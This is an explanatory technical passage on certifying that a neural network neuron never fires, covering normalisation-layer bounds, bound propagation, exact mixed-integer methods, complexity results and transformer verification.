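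## Can it be proved that a neuron never fires on any input?

For some neurons, a calculation from the weights, called a certificate, can show that the pre-activation never rises above zero for any input. The simplest certificate takes one pass through the weights but probably succeeds for few neurons. Exact methods work only on networks much smaller than a language model.

### A limit from the normalisation layer

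In most transformers, the vector that a feed-forward block reads has just passed through a normalisation layer. LayerNorm, the kind that OPT uses, subtracts the average of the vector's d entries and divides by their standard deviation. The result is a vector u whose squared entries average 1. They therefore add up to d, and the length of u is √d. (It is slightly less in practice, because LayerNorm adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

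LayerNorm then multiplies each entry by a learned gain gᵢ and adds a learned offset cᵢ, so the neuron receives xᵢ = gᵢuᵢ + cᵢ. If w′ is the neuron's weight vector after multiplying each weight wᵢ by gᵢ, the pre-activation is

z = w′ · u + w · c + b

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

z ≤ √d · ‖w′‖ + w · c + b

If the right-hand side is zero or less, the neuron is dead on all inputs. This holds whatever the earlier layers produce, because LayerNorm gives it a length of at most √d. The two-input neuron was dead for the same reason, since the layer before it could only output vectors of length 1 or less.

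With a smooth activation function, the certificate shows that the output stays small, not that it is zero.

### Why the limit rarely proves anything

Suppose d = 4,096, w′ has length 1, the offsets are zero and the bias is −8. Since √4,096 = 64, the bound is

z ≤ 64 × 1 − 8 = 56

This is far above zero, so it doesn't prove that the neuron never fires. Yet the neuron would almost never fire if u pointed in a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a fixed vector and a random one has a standard deviation of 1/64, so w′ · u has a standard deviation of 1. The neuron fires only if w′ · u is more than eight standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁶.

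| Bias | Chance of firing on a random direction | Upper bound on z | Cosine similarity needed to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.13% | 61 | above 0.047 |
| −8 | about 6 in 10¹⁶ | 56 | above 0.125 |
| −32 | less than 1 in 10²⁵⁰ | 32 | above 0.5 |
| −64 | zero | 0 | impossible |

Even the neuron in the third row is not certified as dead, because the bound has to allow for the worst direction, which the calculation does not rule out.

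Real inputs don't point in random directions. A cosine similarity of 0.125 means only 1/64 of the input's squared length lies along w′. If an earlier layer writes in that direction, the input can easily reach this similarity, and training tends to create such connections because they make neurons useful.

The certificate is more likely to work for neurons that died long ago, because weight decay shrinks a silent neuron's weights, while developers often exempt the bias. With the learning rate of 0.0001 and decay coefficient of 0.1 used earlier, the weights of the neuron in the example would shrink to an eighth of their length in about 208,000 steps. The bound would then be 64 × 0.125 − 8 = 0, and the neuron would be provably dead. If the bias shrank too, the bound would stay positive and never prove the neuron dead.

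We can tighten the bound. The entries of u add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every entry of w′ doesn't change w′ · u. The shortest vector we can get this way is w′ minus its average, and we can use its length in place of ‖w′‖. For a neuron whose scaled weights are all equal, this length is zero, so a bias of −8 is more than enough to prove that it never fires. Most neurons' weights probably average close to zero already, so the improvement is usually small.

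Nobody appears to have published this calculation for OPT's silent neurons, although it needs no text at all.

### Models without biases

Many newer models have no biases and use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their average. It also has no offsets. The pre-activation is then just

z = w′ · u

If u points the same way as w′, z equals √d · ‖w′‖, which is positive for any neuron with non-zero scaled weights. The upper bound on z is therefore positive for all such neurons, so we can't use the normalisation layer to prove that any of them never fires.

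A neuron without a bias fires on exactly half of all directions, yet *Aurora* and others found many dead neurons in newer models. If such a neuron never fires on 20 million tokens, all of their input vectors must lie on the same side of a flat boundary through the origin. This can happen if the vectors share a large constant part that acts like a negative bias, as it did for many of the sparse-autoencoder features that Simon and colleagues studied.

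A proof would have to show that every text produces this constant part, which can't be determined from the neuron's weights alone. The constant part might be missing at the first token of a text, whose vector can be very different from all the others. So if a neuron without a bias is dead on all inputs, it is because the earlier layers can't produce a vector that activates it.

### Carrying limits through earlier layers

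Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to take earlier layers into account. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input. A neuron's largest possible pre-activation comes from taking the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. The smallest comes from the opposite choices. ReLU turns negative limits into zero, and the results are the limits for the next layer's inputs.

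Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1, and two neurons in the first layer compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

In a small ReLU network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which also lie between 0 and 1. A neuron in the second layer computes z = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5. Interval propagation gives z an upper limit of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it can't prove that the neuron is dead. But h₁ and h₂ can never both be positive, and their sum is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is at most 1. So z never exceeds −0.5, and the neuron is dead for all inputs in this range.

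Linear bound propagation keeps track of such connections. It replaces each ReLU by straight lines above and below it, so that every limit remains a formula in the original inputs. If a pre-activation p lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(p) ≤ u · (p − l) / (u − l)

Here both pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When we add the two inequalities, x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. The upper limit on z is now −0.5, which proves that the neuron is dead.

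The straight lines are still approximations. At x₁ = x₂, h₁ + h₂ is 0, but the linear limit is still 1. Every ReLU that can be on or off adds a gap like this, and the next layer's limits have to allow for the values in the gap as if the neuron could produce them.

Intervals loosen much faster. In a network of plain ReLU layers where every neuron has 4,096 weights of size 1/64, half of them negative, each neuron's weight vector has length 1. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the limits on a first-layer pre-activation are ±64. After the ReLU, the second layer's inputs lie between 0 and 64, so its limits are ±2,048. The third layer's limits are ±65,536. For inputs with random signs, the actual pre-activations in all three layers would mostly stay between −3 and 3.

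In a transformer, each normalisation layer stops this growth by resetting the vector's length, so the propagated limits never have to be looser than the bound from the normalisation layer. But if the limits have already grown beyond that bound, they don't improve on it, and we are left with the certificate from normalisation alone, which fails for almost every neuron.

### Exact answers for small networks

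Exact methods avoid the approximation by treating every ReLU as a switch. Serra and colleagues used one to compress image classifiers in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020). For each neuron, they introduced a variable s that can only be 0 or 1 and split the pre-activation z into a positive part h and a negative part k:

z = h − k, with 0 ≤ h ≤ H · s and 0 ≤ k ≤ K · (1 − s)

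H and K are constants at least as large as h and k can ever be. If s = 1, then k must be 0 and h = z, so the neuron is on. If s = 0, then h must be 0 and the neuron is off. Once all the switches are set, everything else is linear, and computers can maximise a linear quantity quickly. A solver uses mixed-integer linear programming to find the input and switch settings that give the neuron being tested its highest pre-activation. If this maximum is zero or less, the neuron is dead on every allowed input.

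The small network above has two switches and therefore four combinations. With h₁ on and h₂ off, z is x₁ − x₂ − 1.5, which is at most −0.5. The reverse case has the same maximum. With both on or both off, x₁ and x₂ must be equal and z is −1.5. The exact maximum of z is therefore −0.5. A network with 200 neurons has about 10⁶⁰ combinations, but the solver can skip most of them by using limits like those in the last subsection to rule out whole groups that can't exceed the best value found so far.

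Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam trained networks with two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 ReLU neurons to classify handwritten digits. They trained 31 networks for each setting, with or without an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. The table shows how many neurons they could remove without changing the network's output on any allowed image. All the removed neurons were provably dead.

| Neurons in both layers | Removed, no penalty | Removed, mild penalty | Removed, stronger penalty | Time per network |
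|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 4.2 | 10.8 | 28–29 seconds |
| 100 | 0 | 15.1 | 29.4 | 103–112 seconds |
| 200 | 0 | 29.7 | 61.6 | 385–456 seconds |

Networks trained without a penalty had no provably dead neurons. The mild penalty improved accuracy from 98.0% to 98.1% in the largest networks, while the stronger one lowered it to 97.1%. Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadrupled the time.

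An earlier method solved a separate problem for each neuron. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with a single problem for the whole network. It used the fact that a neuron is much easier to prove alive than dead, because one input that makes it fire is enough proof.

1. Run the training images through the network and cross off every neuron that fires. This takes a few seconds.
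2. Have the solver look for an allowed input that makes as many of the remaining neurons fire as possible, and cross those off too.
3. Repeat step 2 until the solver proves that no allowed input makes any remaining neuron fire. Those neurons are dead on all allowed inputs.

The method also finds neurons that are always on, which can sometimes be merged. It was typically about 80 times faster than the older method on handwritten digits and 183 times faster on CIFAR-10 photographs. A network with two layers of 100 neurons took three or four seconds. Serra and colleagues went up to two layers of 800 neurons and five layers of 100, and stopped when most of the digit networks exceeded a three-hour limit. In the larger digit networks, a penalty that left accuracy unchanged made about 20% of the neurons removable. The researchers acknowledge that the approach doesn't work for very large networks.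 One layer of OPT-66b has 23 times as many neurons as their largest classifier, and the model also uses attention and normalisation, which these formulas don't cover.

Step 1 alone is the ordinary test on a sample, and Serra and colleagues checked how reliable it is. On average, 32% of the neurons in the digit networks were always off or always on for the training images, as were about 41% in the CIFAR-10 networks and 42% in the CIFAR-100 networks. On the separate test images, only about 1.2%, 0.6% and 1.2% of these neurons, respectively, behaved differently. The verdict from the training images was therefore right about 99% of the time for new images from the same source, but these figures don't show how the neurons would behave on the rest of the allowed inputs.

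### The box is an assumption

"Allowed" here means that each of an image's 784 pixels has a value between 0 and 1. This box contains every possible greyscale image of that size, and almost all of them look like random noise. A proof that covers the whole box is therefore stronger than most users need, and no such proof exists for a neuron that fires only on noise.

The proof also holds only for inputs inside the box. If somebody feeds the network a pixel value of 2, or rescales the images so that some pixels become negative, a neuron certified as dead may fire. The network is then no longer equivalent to its compressed version.

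Serra and colleagues also tried a smaller set of inputs. The pixel values of an image in the box can add up to anything from 0 to 784, but they allowed only sums between about 15 and 320, the range they had observed in a sample of images. The solver was then faster in 70% of cases, with an average saving of about 18%. But the proof no longer covers digits that are unusually dark or bright. A proof that covers only realistic inputs depends on the data used to decide what is realistic, much as a test on a sample depends on the sample.

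For a language model, a box around the token vectors would also contain vectors that match no token, so the proof might fail even for a neuron that never fires on any text.

### Checking every text

There are finitely many text inputs, so the alternative to a box is to check every one. If a neuron fires on none of them, this proves without approximation that it is dead.

Testing every single token in OPT's vocabulary takes little compute, and the 2.5 billion pairs become manageable if we process each first token once, store the result and then add every possible second token. We also only need to run the first few layers to test the neurons in them. Testing all triples would take about 127 trillion steps, or 700 times the number of tokens in OPT's training data, and no computer could ever test all of the roughly 10^9,623 full-length texts.

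A neuron that never fires on any two-token prompt can still fire on the third token of a longer text. For the first layer, however, we can combine checking with a bound to cover texts of any length. This is simplest in models that have no biases and in which position affects only how much attention each token gets.

In such a model, the vector that reaches a first-layer neuron has two sources before normalisation. One is the embedding e(t) of the current token t. The other is the output of the attention heads, which are the separate units that move information between tokens. Head h takes a weighted average over tokens of a vector a_h(t) that depends only on the token t. The average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so

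w′ · (vector) ≤ max over t of w′ · e(t) + sum over heads h of [ max over t of w′ · a_h(t) ]

RMSNorm divides the vector by a positive number, which can't change the sign of z. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the neuron never fires on any text of any length. With 32 heads and 50,000 tokens, computing the right-hand side takes about 1.65 million dot products per neuron.

Suppose that every token's embedding contributes −3 or less to the neuron's input and that none of the 32 heads can contribute more than 0.05. The total is then at most −3 + 32 × 0.05 = −1.4, so the neuron is provably dead. If one token's embedding contributed +2 instead, this proof would fail, but only texts ending in that token could make the neuron fire, which would considerably narrow the search for activating inputs.

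From the second layer on, each first-layer neuron also contributes to the vector, and the bound must add up all their maximum contributions. If 16,000 neurons can each add at most 0.01, the bound rises by 160. These maxima occur on different texts, and probably no text comes close to reaching all of them, so the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful.

### How hard is the general problem?

Better methods could improve on all of these, but there are limits to how much. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, studied whether, given linear constraints on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, any allowed input gives an allowed output. Whether a neuron can fire is a special case of this problem, in which we cut the network off at that neuron and treat its pre-activation as the output.

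Deciding whether any input makes a neuron fire is NP-complete. We can check a "yes" answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds the answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The check uses the on/off states of the ReLU units, because once we know those, the rest is a linear problem. So if the number of ReLU units is fixed, the question can be answered quickly however many inputs the network has.

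To prove that the problem is hard, Sälzer and Lange turned logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle has n variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". To solve it, we have to make every clause true at once. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, one hidden layer and the output

y = |x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − (one penalty for each clause)

Two ReLU units together compute each |xᵢ − ½|, and one more computes each penalty. For "A or not B or C", with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, the penalty is

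ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

Each |xᵢ − ½| is at most ½, and reaches ½ only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. When every xᵢ is 0 or 1, each clause's penalty is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. So y can reach n/2 only if the puzzle has a solution. If it has none, a short calculation shows that y never exceeds n/2 − 1.

Suppose a second-layer neuron computes z = y − n/2 + ½. If the puzzle has a solution, some input gives z = ½ and the neuron fires; otherwise z is never above −½ and the neuron is dead on the whole box. A fast method that could tell whether any given second-layer neuron is dead would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even if the network's weights and biases can take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

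Every live neuron has a short proof that it is live, which is an input that makes it fire. If every dead neuron also had a short proof that it is dead, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists think is false. So some dead neurons probably have no proof short enough to be practical.

These results describe the worst case. The digit classifiers that took a few seconds to check are also ReLU networks, and their neurons evidently don't encode hard problems.

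### Transformers in theory

For transformers, the input can also grow longer, which makes the problem harder. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text makes a given transformer accept, meaning that its output at the last token reaches a target value. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a similar question but defines acceptance as a dot product above zero at the last token, which is the condition for a neuron without a bias to fire.

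The answers depend heavily on the assumptions. In the table, "hardmax" attention goes only to the highest-scoring tokens and is split equally among any that tie. Ordinary models use softmax, which gives every token some attention.

| Assumptions about the transformer | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardmax attention, position codes that can represent running sums, unlimited precision | any length | undecidable |
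| The same, but with precision that grows slowly (logarithmically) with the text | any length | undecidable |
| Any transformer that a computer can run | at most n tokens | decidable |
| Fixed number of bits per value, repeating position codes, softmax or hardmax | any length | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits per value, any position codes | any length | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
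| Attention to exactly one token, the first or last of those with the highest score | any length | EXPSPACE-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every transformer of that kind, however long it runs. NEXPTIME-hard problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model, even if the program guesses perfectly along the way. EXPSPACE-complete problems can need memory that grows exponentially. The first five rows come from Sälzer and colleagues, and the last comes from Bergsträßer and colleagues. The result in the last row also holds for a fixed number of bits per value.

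The undecidable cases need texts of unlimited length and numbers whose precision is unlimited or keeps growing. A real model has a maximum length and a fixed number of bits, so a program could in principle always answer the question for its neurons. For texts of limited length, Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete if effort is measured against the maximum length n. A proposed solution is a text that the model accepts, which can be checked quickly by running the model on it. If effort is measured against the number of digits in n, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because one more digit allows texts ten times as long. Both results hold for classes that include the hardmax transformers in the first row.

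Bergsträßer and colleagues show how rare an activating input can be by constructing transformers whose shortest accepted text is doubly exponential in the size of the model, with a length of about 2^(2^n) for a model of size n. A neuron that fired only on such a text would be alive mathematically but silent on every text that could fit in a computer. In a model limited to 2,048 tokens, we would be right to count it as dead on all inputs.

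None of this settles the question for ordinary language models. Sälzer and colleagues' hardness and undecidability results rely on hardmax, and they say it is unclear whether similar results hold for softmax. Their construction also lets a token attend to later tokens, which models like OPT don't allow. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax models can carry out any computation if they can write unlimited intermediate text and read it back. No general method can predict in every case what such an idealised model will eventually write, so none can predict in every case whether a neuron will fire while it writes.

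### Verifying actual transformers

Practical work on transformers has mostly used linear bounds. Attention makes this harder than it is for plain ReLU networks, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, two simple limits on their product are

xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y

At x = 1 and y = 0, the first limit is 1 and the second is 0, which is the true value. At x = 0 and y = 1, the second limit is the loose one. An earlier method always used the same limit. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) instead uses whichever limit is smaller at each point. The smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), so the combined limit can be written with a ReLU, and the well-studied straight-line bounds for ReLU then apply.

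They tested the method on ten small transformers that classify sentence sentiment, including TinyBERT, a reduced version of BERT, with 140 tasks for each. Each task was to prove that a classification stays the same when the vectors of chosen words move by no more than a small distance. For most of the 1,400 tasks, the new limits were tighter than the earlier ones but took some extra time. When the limits are too loose, the method raises a false alarm, meaning that it fails to prove something true. For a silent neuron, a false alarm would be an upper limit above zero when no input can make the neuron fire.

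The same limits apply to any neuron inside the model, so one could use them to prove that a neuron stays silent on everything close to a given sentence, which could include versions with a word replaced by a close synonym. Each proof would still cover only a very small part of all inputs, because it starts from one sentence and has to be repeated for each new one.

Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is at "a very early stage". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists only two works on verifying transformers, both about robustness to small changes, and says that general positive results on decidability have yet to be explored. The last claim seems a little too pessimistic, since the fixed-precision results in the table are positive results of this kind, though the methods behind them are far too slow to use.

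Other work tries to make the proofs themselves more reliable. A mistake in the program that computes a certificate, or a difference between the program's version of the model and the real one, can invalidate the certificate. Rounding can matter too. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that with standard computer arithmetic, the value of a dot product can depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms. A neuron whose upper limit is −0.00001 in exact arithmetic might therefore still fire on actual hardware, so it would be sensible to require a wider margin. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses mismatched versions by defining networks in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Its interval and linear bounds apply to the same definition that it uses to run and train the network, so the bounds don't depend on a separate copy of the network.
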